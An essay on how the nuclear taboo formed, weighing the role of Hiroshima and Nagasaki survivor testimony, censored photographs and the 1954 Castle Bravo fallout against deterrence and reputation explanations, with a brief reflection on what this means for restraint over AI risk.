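# The nuclear taboo, survivor testimony and images of harm: how restraint is built, and what AI risk lacks

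## What the nuclear taboo is and how horror might produce it

The nuclear taboo is a shared belief that no state may use nuclear weapons first, whatever the military advantage. No state has used a nuclear weapon in war since the United States dropped atomic bombs on Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August 1945, although the world's arsenals held nearly 70,000 of them at their peak in the 1980s. The usual explanation is deterrence, the fear of retaliation in kind. Since the 1990s, some scholars have added a moral explanation, that revulsion at what the bombs did became a prohibition that governments felt bound by.

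Survivors of the two bombings, known as hibakusha, are central to the popular version of this story. Their organisation, Nihon Hidankyo, won the Nobel Peace Prize in 2024, and the Norwegian Nobel Committee's *Presentation Speech 2024* (2024) honours it for showing through witness testimony that nuclear weapons must never be used again. The speech is a tribute, however, and does not show whether testimony ever influenced anyone with the power to order a nuclear strike.

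In the 1950s the people who ran American defence policy expected the bomb to become just another weapon. *Stigmatizing the Bomb* (Tannenwald, 2005) quotes Admiral Arthur Radford, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, predicting in 1956 that the whole world would accept nuclear weapons as soon as people could get hold of them. Military history and government policy both supported his prediction. Armies have usually come to treat a new weapon as legitimate once somebody has introduced it, and from 1953 the Eisenhower administration wrote "tactical" nuclear weapons, small ones meant for the battlefield, into the plans of all the armed services. Secretary of State John Foster Dulles campaigned to persuade the public that the line between nuclear and conventional arms was false. In March 1955 President Eisenhower told reporters that against strictly military targets he saw no reason not to use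 nuclear weapons "just exactly as you would use a bullet or anything else".

The campaign failed. In 1957 Dulles told the National Security Council that world opinion was not ready for nuclear weapons in local conflicts, and that using them would make America look as ruthless as Germany once had. He still thought world opinion would come to accept them. Within a few years, Secretary of State Dean Rusk and Secretary of Defense Robert McNamara, who served under Presidents Kennedy and Johnson, found using such weapons largely unthinkable.

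### Norm, stigma, taboo and tradition

A norm is a shared standard of what a state or person should or should not do, and a taboo is a particularly forceful norm. Anthropologists use the word "taboo" for prohibitions against doing, saying or touching something dangerous. Stigma is the disgrace attached to a weapon itself, whatever the purpose of its use. Some scholars reject the word "taboo" for the nuclear case and prefer "tradition of non-use", by which they mean something weaker than a taboo, a habit of restraint sustained by prudence and concern for reputation.

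Tannenwald distinguishes the taboo, which is a belief about behaviour, from the behaviour itself, the long run of years without a nuclear attack. The absence of attacks proves little on its own, because it could have many causes. The evidence for a taboo has to come from how people talked and reasoned, from treaties and institutions, and from changes in military policy.

She calls the belief a taboo because it is a prohibition, it concerns a danger, and people expect awful or unknowable consequences if anyone breaks it. It also draws a bright line, so using one small bomb on an isolated target crosses it as surely as destroying a city. She adds that the people involved saw it as a taboo themselves. Dulles complained in October 1953 that "somehow or other" his government had to remove the taboo on these weapons, when there was hardly any tradition of non-use. She argues that if leaders believe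 a prohibition binds them, that belief can change what they do.

She also concedes that no treaty banned the use of nuclear weapons outright when she wrote. The one that now does, the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons of 2017, binds only the states that have joined it. She acknowledges that nuclear states may own the weapons and rehearse using them, which is hard to imagine with a taboo like the Hindu one on eating beef. She also considers the nuclear taboo more fragile than the taboo on incest, which survives countless violations because most of them stay hidden and a large society remains to condemn them. A nuclear attack would happen in full view of a small society of states with few means of containing the damage.

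Stigma deserves separate attention because it can persist even when no one is expected to suffer. In his Nobel lecture, *An Astonishing Sixty Years*, the economist Thomas Schelling (2005) recalls a 1970s proposal to generate clean electricity by exploding tiny thermonuclear bombs in underground caverns. American arms controllers and energy analysts rejected it unanimously, although the explosions were not going to kill anyone. As far as Schelling could tell, they thought the objection too obvious to state. By then the aversion applied to any nuclear explosion. The victims of 1945 may have helped create it, but it no longer depended on the prospect of new victims.

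### Four pathways

How did the belief form? Tannenwald describes four pathways, and human suffering matters much more to some than to others.

Testimony and images play their most obvious role in pressure from society. Protest groups, churches, scientists and international bodies supply information, frame the weapon as a moral problem and push governments to respond. From 1954, after the first American hydrogen bomb tests, a movement of this kind spread through North America, Western Europe and Japan. In her view, one of its main achievements was to persuade people who had seen the bomb as a very large explosive that it was closer to poison. There is good evidence that public pressure affected American leaders. Eisenhower and Dulles, who did not share the emerging taboo, repeatedly named public opinion as a constraint on them.

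But the largest protests drew on fear of radioactive fallout from weapons tests, which threatened the health of the protesters and their children. This fear was different from horror at what had happened to strangers in Japan nine years earlier. The American public had known since 1945 that the bomb destroyed cities, but stayed mostly quiet about it until the early 1950s.

States can also use stigma against each other, which Tannenwald calls normative power politics. The Soviet Union had the larger conventional army and depended less on nuclear weapons, so a ban on their use would have constrained it less than the United States. It regularly proposed one through the 1940s and 1950s while building its own bombs. The Stockholm petition of 1950, launched by the communist-led World Peace Council, quickly gathered 500 million signatures. A government can invoke horror for this purpose whether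 or not it feels any. Tannenwald thinks Soviet propaganda worked partly because it matched what Western activists and developing countries already believed, which made it harder for American leaders to dismiss.

Horror can act on the conscience of individual leaders without reaching a mass audience. President Truman halted further atomic bombing on 10 August 1945, the day after Nagasaki, when reports and photographs of the effects reached him. He told his cabinet that the thought of killing another 100,000 people was too horrible. Of the episodes in Tannenwald's account, this one comes closest to a picture stopping a decision-maker from using the weapons. But Truman went on to start an immense build-up of nuclear arms, which is a reason not to expect too much of pictures. Other leaders have held back because they concluded that the weapons had little military use, a judgement that doesn't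 depend on pictures.

The last pathway is repetition. Each time a state declines to use the bomb, it adds to a precedent that eventually feels like an obligation, much as custom becomes law. The original reasons hardly matter, since non-use strengthens the precedent even when it results from fear, a shortage of bombs or luck. Schelling points to President Johnson's 1964 statement that no nation had used the atom against another for "19 peril-filled years". Johnson was treating those years as an achievement that a single attack would destroy. This pathway doesn't require testimony, which at most helps explain why people began counting the years without nuclear use.

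Some of the groundwork for the nuclear taboo had even less to do with public feeling. Before a weapon can carry a special disgrace, people have to put it in a separate category. A United Nations commission did this in August 1948, when it defined "weapons of mass destruction" to include atomic, radiological, chemical and biological arms. The category became a basis for the taboo, but its language went back to a communiqué that the engineer Vannevar Bush had drafted in 1945, and Bush later said he had been thinking mainly of biological weapons.

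### Rival explanations

Deterrence is the leading explanation for nuclear restraint, and it accounts well for restraint between two states that can destroy each other. Tannenwald's *The Nuclear Taboo* (2007) describes cases that deterrence doesn't explain. The United States held back when it had a nuclear monopoly or an overwhelming lead, and later in wars against opponents with no bomb, as did Britain in the Falklands and the Soviet Union in Afghanistan. Non-nuclear states have attacked nuclear ones, apparently without expecting a nuclear reply. Sweden, Switzerland and other countries that could have built the bomb, and had no American security guarantee, did not build it.

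A defender of deterrence can reply that an enemy without the bomb may have an ally with one, and that a state that breaks the precedent today may be the target tomorrow. The political scientist John Mueller goes further and argues that rich countries were becoming less willing to fight major wars anyway, so nuclear weapons were irrelevant. Non-events are hard to explain, and Tannenwald claims only that no explanation of the restraint works without the taboo, not that the taboo accounts for most of it. Her claim is modest enough to withstand most of these replies, but it makes the size of the moral effect very hard to determine.

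T. V. Paul attributes nuclear restraint to reputation, whereas Tannenwald emphasizes morality. In Paul (2009), *The Tradition of Non-Use of Nuclear Weapons*, the tradition starts from the weapon's horrendous material effects, which became clearer after the hydrogen bomb tests. Because everyone knows these effects, a state that used the bomb would look monstrous and set a bad precedent, so nuclear states deter themselves. Paul calls scientists, strategists, peace movements and the leaders of developing countries "reputation arbiters" whose arguments increase the damage that using the bomb would do to a state's reputation. Horror matters in this account, but leaders need not feel it themselves to hold back, as long as they know that others do.

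Paul (2010), *Taboo or tradition?*, makes a strong objection to the word "taboo": people do not debate whether to break a real taboo, whereas nuclear states have published strategies for using the bomb and have considered using it in several crises. Paul calls the restraint a tradition, which can change under enough pressure. Tannenwald, answering a similar argument by Scott Sagan, replies that leaders themselves described the restraint as a taboo and felt obliged to observe it. She adds that prohibitions are rarely complete at first, and that the list of acceptable exceptions narrows over time. Paul and Tannenwald are closer on the present state of the restraint than their terms suggest. They differ most over what would happen after a violation. A tradition, in Paul's account, would give way once keeping it was no longer advantageous, while a taboo might grow stronger in response to the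 shock.

Schelling is associated with a less emotional explanation, the focal point. When people need to coordinate and cannot easily negotiate, they settle on whatever solution stands out. A ban on all nuclear weapons stands out more than a ban on those above a certain size, which would invite haggling over the limit. His lecture gives many examples of such limits from elsewhere in war. Chinese aircraft based in Manchuria touched down on North Korean airstrips before attacking American forces, to comply with an unwritten rule that raids began in Korea. Nobody needed photographs of victims to recognize that limit. Tannenwald answers that the line between nuclear and other weapons did not stand out naturally, since Dulles spent years trying to erase it and other people had to defend it. The focal point explains very well why the prohibition covers small bombs as well as large ones, but it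 explains less about the disgrace attached to nuclear weapons. Schelling himself speaks of a "curse" on them.

Goddard and Larkin (2025), in *Nuclear Shibboleths*, object to the way the whole argument divides reason from morality. They find two mechanisms under "reason", the damage retaliation would do and the credibility of the threat to retaliate. They also split "morality" into the taboo on the weapon itself and the rule that soldiers must not target civilians or kill them out of proportion to a military aim. This second distinction matters once weapons can kill far fewer civilians. They cite an estimate that an American strike on China's missile silos with existing long-range missiles would kill three to four million people, and that low-yield precision weapons might reduce the deaths to as few as 700. That reduction would remove most of the objection based on civilian deaths, but the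 strike would still violate the taboo on nuclear weapons.

They also think scholars have treated norms too much like fixed barriers, when people live among several norms at once and argue over which should govern. In the 1980s American Catholic bishops condemned deterrence for relying on mass slaughter, and the strategist Albert Wohlstetter replied that this was a reason to build more precise nuclear weapons. Testimony therefore won't necessarily turn people against a weapon. Listeners who hear an account of burned civilians can conclude either that the weapon should never be used again or that it should be made more precise. In *Five Questions on the Logic of Nuclear Nonuse* (2025), Goddard says nobody knows how the new weapons will affect restraint.

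### From harm to rule

The claim that horror produced the taboo is really a chain of claims, any of which could be false in a given case:

1. Harm occurs, and people can trace it to the weapon.
2. Somebody records it, in photographs, medical findings or testimony.
3. People elsewhere see the record. Governments can interfere here, as the American government did in the 1950s when it withheld information about radiation hazards.
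4. What they see changes their opinion of the weapon. This does not follow automatically: about 86 per cent of Americans surveyed shortly after the war approved of the atomic bombings.
5. The changed opinion reaches those who decide, because they come to share it or because they fear its consequences.
6. It becomes a rule, in a treaty, in military doctrine or in a habit that officials no longer question.

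All six steps can occur in the right order without horror having caused the restraint. Opinion may have turned because people feared for themselves, and a rule may have come from a rival's diplomacy or from a stalemate that suited both sides. The better test is whether each step happened because of the one before it, and whether some other cause present at the time would have brought it about anyway.

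AI systems have not caused catastrophic harm, meaning mass death or a lasting loss of human control, so there are no survivors or photographs of such harm to help build restraint. If the nuclear prohibition depended on them, anyone who wants comparable restraint over AI before a catastrophe has to find something else that can change opinion and reach the people who decide.

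## Hiroshima and Nagasaki: censored photographs and survivors who testified

In 1945, 86 per cent of Americans approved of the atomic bombings, but they had seen almost nothing of what the bombs did to people. That June, a committee of scientists from the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that made the bomb, had warned in its Franck Report that a surprise attack on Japan might set off "a wave of horror and repulsion" around the world. Hook (1988), in *Roots of Nuclearism*, argues that no such wave came in large part because of censorship, first by Japan and then by the United States.

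Public indifference also had causes other than censorship. Americans had just come through a brutal war in which propaganda encouraged them to despise the Japanese, and Allied bombers had already burned Tokyo, Hamburg and Dresden. Tannenwald puts the death toll of the March 1945 firebombing of Tokyo at 80,000 to 100,000, more than her figure for the immediate deaths at Hiroshima.

### Truman's order and the first reports

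President Truman knew more than the public did. On 10 August he ordered that no more atomic bombs be dropped without his express permission. Until then the air force had standing orders to drop them as they became ready, and the next was due in about a week. Henry Wallace, his secretary of commerce, recorded in his diary that Truman spoke of the horror of killing another 100,000 people and disliked killing "all those kids".

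It is hard to say how much the photographs contributed. Japan's offer to surrender reached Washington the same day, which gave Truman a diplomatic reason to wait. No American had yet entered either city, so any pictures he saw must have been taken from the air. They would have shown flattened streets but no recognisable victims, so he had to imagine the children.

In Japan, military censors played down the attack for the first week. On 7 August the *Asahi Shimbun*, a leading daily, reported that incendiary bombs had slightly damaged Hiroshima. The next evening the physicist Yoshio Nishina told the prime minister's office that the city was destroyed and tens of thousands were dead. Officials still kept advising people to trust their air-raid shelters and wear white underwear to protect against burns.

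After the surrender on 15 August, Japanese newspapers had about a month of near freedom, and Hook finds that they used it to report from the victims' point of view. The *Asahi* printed its first pictures of the ruined cities and described patients screaming for someone to kill them. On 29 August it reported autopsy evidence from Masao Tsuzuki, a Tokyo surgeon, that radiation was killing people with no more than a scratch. A week later the London *Daily Express* published a similar account by Wilfred Burchett, an Australian reporter who had reached Hiroshima's hospitals without permission.

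Brigadier General Thomas Farrell, deputy chief of the Manhattan Project, told Burchett that he had fallen victim to Japanese propaganda. Some of the official ignorance about radiation was genuine, because the bomb's planners had assumed that the blast would first kill anyone close enough to receive a dangerous dose. But Harry Daghlian, a scientist at the Los Alamos laboratory, had received a fatal dose in an accident on 21 August, and he was dying of radiation sickness while Farrell was denying its effects in Tokyo.

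Farrell then visited Hiroshima himself. The *Asahi* quoted him as saying that something so horrible should never be used again. William Laurence of the *New York Times*, who also worked for the War Department, omitted that remark and reported Farrell's denial that the bomb had left dangerous radioactivity behind.

Tannenwald explains that American officials feared people would compare radiation to poison gas, which President Roosevelt had denounced as inhumane in 1943. Other cities had burned during the war, but a weapon that sickened people for weeks might be classed with those that civilised states had already rejected. The effort to suppress the evidence shows that officials thought it could stigmatise the bomb, though they may have overestimated its effect.

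### The Press Code and the seized film

On 19 September 1945 the American-led occupation authorities imposed a Press Code of ten rules, none of which mentioned the atomic bomb. One rule prohibited anything that might "disturb the public tranquillity" and another destructive criticism of the Allied Powers, and censors could apply both to almost any account of the victims. As Yabui explains in *Striving to fill voids in Hiroshima, Chugoku Shimbun and the Press Code*, national newspapers had to submit proofs in advance and close up the gaps where censors had cut, so that readers would not notice.

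According to counts by the historian Satoru Ubuki, cited by Hook, the *Asahi* carried more than a hundred items about the bomb in the six weeks before the code, with coverage on all but three days. In the following ten and a half months it carried 99, two-thirds of them dispatches from abroad, and criticism of the bombings disappeared.

Censors also held back survivors' books. They suppressed *Masako Does Not Collapse*, a fifteen-year-old girl's account, because it implied that the bombing was a crime against humanity. Takashi Nagai's *The Bells of Nagasaki* came out in 1949 after a two-year delay, on condition that the publisher append an American text about Japanese atrocities in Manila. The restrictions on medical research were worse, because Japanese doctors treating injuries they had never seen before could not publish their findings for one another until January 1949.

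Historians disagree about how severe the system was. The Hiroshima newspaper Chugoku Shimbun (2023) searched microfilm of the publications that the occupation had collected for censorship and found 1,505 of its own articles on the bombing. Censors had processed 679 of these, after publication, and only one surviving file records a violation, for mentioning General MacArthur, the head of the occupation. Yabui (2024), later in the same series, traced ten banned and eleven shortened pieces at national newspapers and agencies, most of which concerned the growing nuclear rivalry with the Soviet Union. But the authorities destroyed many of the files, and articles that editors were afraid to commission left no record. Japanese readers always knew that the bombings had happened, but for four years they read much less about what the bombs had done to people and almost nothing that blamed anyone.

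Control over film was tighter. The journalist Greg Mitchell, in *Hiroshima Film Cover-up Exposed*, describes how American military police stopped a Japanese newsreel crew in Nagasaki in October 1945 and how headquarters confiscated all 26,000 feet of its film. An American crew under Lieutenant Daniel McGovern then shot 90,000 feet in colour, about a fifth of it in Hiroshima and Nagasaki, including hospital patients showing their burns to the camera. The military classified both sets of film as secret. Four of the Japanese film-makers had secretly ordered a duplicate of their footage and hid it in a ceiling until the occupation ended.

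McGovern told Mitchell decades later that Pentagon officials "didn't want the general public to know what their weapons had done" while they were planning more tests. This is one man's memory of what others had told him. A 1947 memorandum gives a procedural reason, that the Atomic Energy Commission had to clear the information first. These reasons could both be true, but neither explains why the colour film stayed locked away for more than thirty years.

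### Hersey in 1946, Life in 1952

Written accounts reached Americans long before pictures did. On 31 August 1946 *The New Yorker* devoted an entire issue to "Hiroshima" by the reporter John Hersey. He followed six survivors, among them a clerk, a tailor's widow with three children, two doctors and a German priest, from the minute before the explosion through the months of sickness that followed. He wrote in a flat style and made no argument. The issue sold out, and American radio broadcast the full text, which soon became a best-selling book.

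Hersey described named people to American readers as a neighbour might, while censors kept such accounts from Japanese readers. But his article's effect on policy is difficult to find. The best evidence that it worried anyone in power is the official defence that followed. In February 1947 Henry Stimson, the former secretary of war, published a long justification of the bombings in *Harper's*, arguing that they had saved lives. In a draft written in September 1946, his former assistant Harvey Bundy even claimed that the planners had chosen the height of the explosion to limit radioactive poisoning. Tannenwald cites the historian Barton Bernstein, who thinks this claim was probably untrue and reveals more about official anxieties after Hiroshima than about planning before it. The American public remained quiet about the bomb for several more years.

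Yoshito Matsushige, a photographer for the *Chugoku Shimbun*, took the only five pictures known to show central Hiroshima clearly on the day of the attack. Two show injured people at Miyuki Bridge, 2.2 kilometres from the point beneath the explosion. Three of the pictures appeared in a local evening paper in July 1946. The *Chugoku Shimbun* reports that a researcher later found an occupation memorandum that judged the article a violation, though Matsushige recalled only a mild reprimand and a request for copies. In Nagasaki, the army photographer Yosuke Yamahata walked through the ruins on 10 August 1945 under orders to collect material for propaganda. He photographed corpses, burned children and dazed survivors.

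The occupation ended in April 1952. That August, seven years after the bombings, the magazine *Asahi Graph* published a special issue of photographs of the victims, and in September *Life* printed pictures by both men for American readers. The photographs in both magazines were black and white. American public television showed sixteen minutes of the Japanese newsreel in August 1970, after the commercial networks declined it. The colour film reached American audiences only in 1982, after a Japanese campaign bought a copy from the National Archives with contributions from 200,000 people.

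### From silence to testimony

Few survivors spoke in public during those first years, partly because many were ill. Rossiyskaya Gazeta's *Japan Creates Archives of Hibakusha Memories* (2026), based on a report by the Japanese broadcaster NHK, says that employers refused to hire some survivors, insurers refused them life insurance, and others moved to Tokyo to hide in the crowd. Survivors who testified identified themselves to employers and prospective in-laws as people the bomb had contaminated. Censorship discouraged many from writing, and guilt probably silenced others. Yoshiko Yanagawa, who was 16 when the bomb struck Hiroshima, later regretted fleeing past injured people who were calling for help.

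Fallout from an American hydrogen bomb test reached a Japanese fishing boat in 1954 and set off a national petition movement, which gave the survivors an audience. They formed Nihon Hidankyo in Nagasaki on 10 August 1956 to seek the abolition of nuclear weapons and compensation from the Japanese state. Until then they had received no government support. In 1957 the state began issuing certificates that entitled them to medical treatment.

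Hidankyo's international work grew slowly. *Japanese Non-State Actors’ Under-Recognised Contributions to the International Anti-Nuclear Weapons Movement* (Chin, Govindasamy and Md Akhir, 2022) counts twelve overseas visits from 1957 to 1978, most of them by a single survivor. By 2019 the total had reached 175 visits by 685 survivors. In 1975 Hidankyo asked the United Nations for a treaty banning nuclear weapons, and ten years later it sent delegations to all five nuclear powers recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

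In the 1990s it joined a campaign for an opinion from the International Court of Justice on whether international law permits nuclear weapons. Supporters in Japan collected more than three million of the campaign's four million signatures, and Japanese lawyers sent the judges photographs and films of the victims. In 1996 the court held that using the weapons would generally be unlawful, but it left open the case of a state whose survival was at stake, which is when a government is most likely to consider using them.

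### One testimony, taken apart

Sumiteru Taniguchi was 16 and delivering mail by bicycle in Nagasaki when the heat of the explosion burned the skin off his back. He spent nearly two years in hospital, much of it lying face down, and lived with pain until he died in 2017, aged 88. An American serviceman had photographed his back in the months after the bombing. After the photograph emerged from American archives in 1970, Taniguchi often held it up while he spoke. Chin and colleagues report that he took part in 396 protests and addressed three Non-Proliferation Treaty review conferences.

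Unlike a casualty figure, his testimony comes from a named witness whom listeners can question, which makes it harder to dismiss as propaganda. The photograph and the scars confirm each other. His audience in 2010 could see from the 65-year-old wound that the harm had not ended in 1945. He ended the speech by demanding that governments eliminate the weapons so that nobody else would suffer as he had.

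Taniguchi could prove what a nuclear explosion does to a body, but the demand does not follow from that alone. A defender of deterrence can accept every word of his testimony and reply that the threat of such injuries prevents war. His testimony was strongest against the claim, made by Dulles and Radford in the 1950s, that the bomb is just another weapon.

Chin and colleagues write that testimony is considered the most effective way to make people aware of what the weapons do. Their evidence is mostly interviews with survivors, campaigners and sympathetic experts. One campaigner told them that meeting survivors had changed his life. Such interviews are unlikely to include people who were unmoved by testimony.

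### The Nobel committee's claim

In its *Announcement* (2024), the Norwegian Nobel Committee describes a global movement that arose in response to the bombings and a norm that gradually developed. It credits Hidankyo and other survivors with a large part in establishing the taboo. The dates put some limits on that causal claim.

| Year | Sign of restraint | What the American public could see of the victims |
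|---|---|---|
| 1945 | Truman stops further atomic bombing without his permission | Scattered press reports, which officials denied |
| 1946 | Congress gives custody of the bombs to a civilian commission; the first UN resolution calls for their elimination | Hersey's article, from August |
| 1948 | A UN commission defines "weapons of mass destruction" | Little more |
| 1950 | Truman recoils from using the bomb in Korea | Little more |
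| 1953 | Dulles complains that a taboo exists | Photographs in *Life*, from September 1952 |
| 1960s | Rusk and McNamara find use largely unthinkable | The photographs, but neither film |

Truman's restraint came before any wide release of images. He told officials that the military should not have custody of the bomb because it was "used to wipe out women and children and unarmed people". He had reports that the public lacked, and he was responsible for the bomb's use. Secretary of State Dulles was already complaining about a taboo three years before Hidankyo existed, so the organisation can't have created it.

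The photographs published in 1952 fit the dates better, since they appeared a year before Dulles's complaint. But the United States tested its first hydrogen bomb in autumn 1952, and Soviet campaigns against nuclear weapons had been running for years. The timing alone can't separate the effect of the photographs from the effect of much larger bombs.

Later releases provide a rough test of how images alone affect opinion. American broadcasters widely used the colour film for the fiftieth anniversary in 1995, but Mitchell, who had written about its suppression, found no strong shift in American attitudes to the use of the bomb. By then, however, most viewers had settled views about 1945, and someone may defend that decision while opposing any future use. Erik Barnouw, who made the 1970 documentary, believed that earlier release would have made it much harder for Congress to fund more bombs,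 though nobody can now check this.

Hidankyo can still be credited with strengthening the taboo, which is a more modest claim than the committee's. *Japanese A-Bomb Survivors Group Wins Nobel Peace Prize* (Kuramitsu, 2024) describes the award as recognition for this, and almost all of Hidankyo's overseas work came after the taboo had formed. People need to keep restating a precedent, particularly once the officials who remember 1945 have gone. Terumi Tanaka did so at 92, when he gave the organisation's Nobel lecture. *Japanese survivor of atomic bomb recalls its horrors in Nobel Peace Prize* (Manila Bulletin, 2024) reports that he named Russia's threats over Ukraine and an Israeli minister's talk of nuclear use in Gaza, and said it saddened and angered him that the taboo might be broken.

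### Whose suffering, and which pictures

Critics of the testimony complain that it often begins on the morning of 6 August 1945 and leaves out the years Japan had spent killing civilians across Asia. The occupation authorities made this point by attaching the Manila text to Nagai's book. The critics have some grounds. Hook reports that at least one Japanese official proposed a worldwide campaign about the horrors of the bombings to counterbalance Allied accusations of war crimes.

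Hook replies that the survivors condemn the weapon for its cruelty to human beings, whatever their nationality, so pointing to Japan's crimes does not rebut them. The argument is sound, but an audience in Manila or Seoul may still hear a country excusing itself. The survivors' conduct is more persuasive. In a 1963 court case, they still held that the bombings were illegal, while the Japanese government, by then an American ally, retreated from its wartime protest that they were. Hidankyo rejects war itself as well as nuclear weapons, according to *Nihon Hidankyo awarded Nobel Peace Prize* (Miyano, 2024). The head of its Tokyo affiliate told the German broadcaster DW in 2026 that Japan's present military build-up makes his blood boil.

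The neglect of Korean victims is harder to answer. Japan ruled Korea until 1945, and both cities had Korean labourers, many of whom Japan had brought over by force. Hook mentions them only in his last footnote. Jiro Hamasumi, Hidankyo's secretary-general, concedes in the interview *Nobel Prize Helps Aging Hibakusha Pass Antinuclear Torch* that even in Japan few people know that many survivors were Korean. He thinks the Nobel Prize has helped by giving the organisation more chances to explain this, and Hidankyo is sending speakers to South Korea this year. Wider recognition of Korean victims would also help defend the testimony against the charge of national self-pity.

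Most people still picture the mushroom cloud when they think of the bomb, although photographs and films of victims have been available for decades. Herbert Sussan, who served in McGovern's crew, recalled that Americans at home had seen only blasted buildings and the cloud. The cloud is shown from the attackers' side, from too far away to show any people. It conveys enormous power, which can make a weapon attractive as well as frightening.

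### After the survivors

Japan's welfare ministry counted 91,105 survivors with official certificates at the end of March 2026, Jiji Press reported in *Number of Hibakusha Drops to 91,100*. Their average age was 86.66. The number had fallen by 8,025 in a year, after peaking at 372,264 in 1981.

Hidankyo once had affiliates in all 47 prefectures, but those in 13 have disbanded. According to Jiji Press's *Aging of Hibakusha Puts Nihon Hidankyo at Crossroads* (2026), Hidankyo plans to decide by the summer of 2027 whether the national organisation should dissolve or continue under the survivors' children, who already run some of the local groups. At an October 2026 meeting, covered in Jiji Press's *Nihon Hidankyo Hears Calls to Pass Cause to 2nd Generation*, the Hiroshima group argued for continuing, while the Nagasaki group was undecided.

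Since 2012, the city of Hiroshima has trained "memory keepers", who each learn one survivor's story and tell it on that person's behalf, often in schools. The Japan Times reported that there were about 240 of them in 2025, when only 29 survivors in the city's programme were still willing and able to speak in public. A trained speaker can pass on the survivor's name, details and demand, but has no scars to show and cannot answer questions about things the survivor never discussed.

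Archives preserve survivors' own words rather than someone else's retelling, but they don't allow conversation. Michiko Murata, who heads a Tokyo office that helps survivors, wants their written records preserved as a common human inheritance, because she thinks their words convey the danger more clearly than statistics do. Interactive recordings are meant to keep some of the conversation. A survivor answers hundreds of questions on camera, and software later matches a visitor's question to the closest recorded answer.

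## The Lucky Dragon and strontium-90: fallout victims and the test ban

On 1 March 1954 the United States exploded a hydrogen bomb, code-named Castle Bravo, at Bikini Atoll in the Marshall Islands, a Pacific territory it governed in trust for the United Nations. The bomb's designers expected a yield of six megatons, or six million tons of TNT. The actual yield was 15 megatons, about a thousand times that of the Hiroshima bomb. Physicists usually attribute the excess to lithium-7, a fuel ingredient that the designers had expected to contribute little. The exact reason is still secret, according to the National Security Archive's *60th Anniversary of Castle BRAVO Nuclear Test* (2014), a collection of declassified documents.

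For people nearby, the position of the bomb mattered as much as its size. It stood on a coral reef, and the fireball sucked up some ten million tons of pulverised coral, which picked up radioactive material and fell back as pale ash. The largest Soviet test, in October 1961, was more than three times as powerful but produced far less fallout, because its fireball never touched the ground. American officials blamed a change in the wind for the contamination. Kunkle and Ristvet (2013) reject that explanation in *Castle Bravo*, a history published by an American defence agency. They add that a hydrogen bomb test in 1952 had dropped little fallout nearby, which encouraged planners to think they did not need to evacuate anyone in advance.

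### The crew and the tuna

The *Lucky Dragon No. 5*, a Japanese tuna boat with a crew of 23, was fishing about 85 miles east of the explosion. It was outside the zone that the American navy had closed to shipping to keep out spies rather than to protect anyone's health. Nobody had warned the crew, and American search planes had missed them. Ash began falling on the boat about an hour and a half after the blast, as Brookings' *Castle Bravo* recounts.

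The US government had announced only that it would hold tests in the Pacific that year. The secret came out when the boat reached its home port of Yaizu on 14 March with a sick crew. In May, American government doctors found radioactive material in the men's urine. The men's white blood cell counts were so low that the doctors thought it unwise to assume everyone would recover. Later research put the crew's exposure at 290 roentgens, more than 70 times the limit for the Americans who ran the tests.

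Lewis Strauss, chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, suggested to the president's press secretary that the boat was probably a "Red spy ship". The American embassy asked whether any of the fishermen had communist relatives, and the Japanese Foreign Ministry found none. American specialists offered to help treat the crew but, for security reasons, would not tell the Japanese doctors what the ash contained. But the occupation and its censorship had ended two years earlier and Japan had no atomic secrecy law, so information about the fallout soon reached the newspapers. Strauss added to the alarm on 31 March, when he told reporters that a hydrogen bomb could destroy any city.

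Aikichi Kuboyama, the boat's radio operator, died on 23 September 1954. The cause is still disputed. American doctors in Japan blamed "serious overtreatment", since he had received at least 73 transfusions of blood and plasma, and two-thirds of the crew caught hepatitis. Kunkle and Ristvet, who report this view at length, worked for a weapons laboratory and a defence agency, both of which had a stake in the question. But the hepatitis figures make it plausible that treatment contributed to his death, though he needed it only because of the ash. The Japanese public saw him as the first person killed by a hydrogen bomb, and the medical dispute was unlikely to change that.

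Far more people encountered the test through food. Radioactive tuna turned up in Japanese catches. The United States responded to the incident by enlarging the closed zone tenfold, to 570,000 square miles, which shut fishing boats out of a large part of the ocean. Tamaki Uemura, president of the Japanese Young Women's Christian Association, wrote to President Eisenhower's wife that fish was a "must item" in the Japanese diet. In July an American cannery found three radioactive tuna imported from Japan, and the State Department decided not to tell even its own embassy in Tokyo.

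Women in Suginami, a residential ward of Tokyo, started collecting signatures against hydrogen bombs in May 1954. By August 1955 the national campaign had gathered more than 30 million, roughly a third of Japan's population. That month its organisers held the first World Conference against Atomic and Hydrogen Bombs in Hiroshima. Chin and colleagues explain that the conference finally gave survivors of the 1945 bombings a platform, a year before they founded Nihon Hidankyo. Survivors had been living among the public for a decade, but people went to hear them only after becoming afraid of what was in their fish.

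### The islanders

Some five hours after the test, ash started to fall on Rongelap, an atoll about 110 miles away. According to Brookings, some inhabitants took it for snow, played in it and ate it. Others understood what was happening. Jabwe, the island's health practitioner, had felt the blast and guessed that the powder was fallout. He tried to stop people drinking the contaminated water, although a drought had already limited them to half a litre each a day.

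American ships and aircraft took the 64 people off Rongelap two days after the test, along with 18 who were fishing at a neighbouring atoll. Strauss later claimed the evacuation had been immediate. The task force estimated the dose on Rongelap at 130 roentgens, about 33 times the limit for its own staff. In the following weeks the islanders lost hair and developed burns where ash had touched bare skin, the worst of them on the tops of their feet. Another 154 people left Utirik, which was farther away and received a smaller dose.

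The task force left about 400 people on Ailuk, the next atoll to the south. It expected them to receive somewhat less than 20 roentgens over their lifetimes, several times the staff limit. Kunkle and Ristvet find that two available ships could have evacuated everyone. They suspect commanders feared a fatal accident during an evacuation. In all, about 665 islanders received excessive radiation.

One of the fishermen may have had a higher dose than anyone on Rongelap, but the islanders were far more numerous, included children, and lost their homes. The United States returned them to the atoll in 1957, when it was still seriously contaminated, although its own doctors had advised against any further exposure for at least twelve years. In 1985 more than 300 of them left again, on a ship belonging to the environmental group Greenpeace.

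As early as 20 April 1954, representatives of the Marshall Islands' congress petitioned the United Nations to stop the tests or, failing that, to ensure precautions, safety instruction and compensation. They wrote that land was the "very life of the people". American officials called these requests "eminently reasonable", but defended the tests as serving peace and security and denied that the islanders had any medical reason to expect permanent effects. The United States continued testing in the Marshall Islands until 1958.

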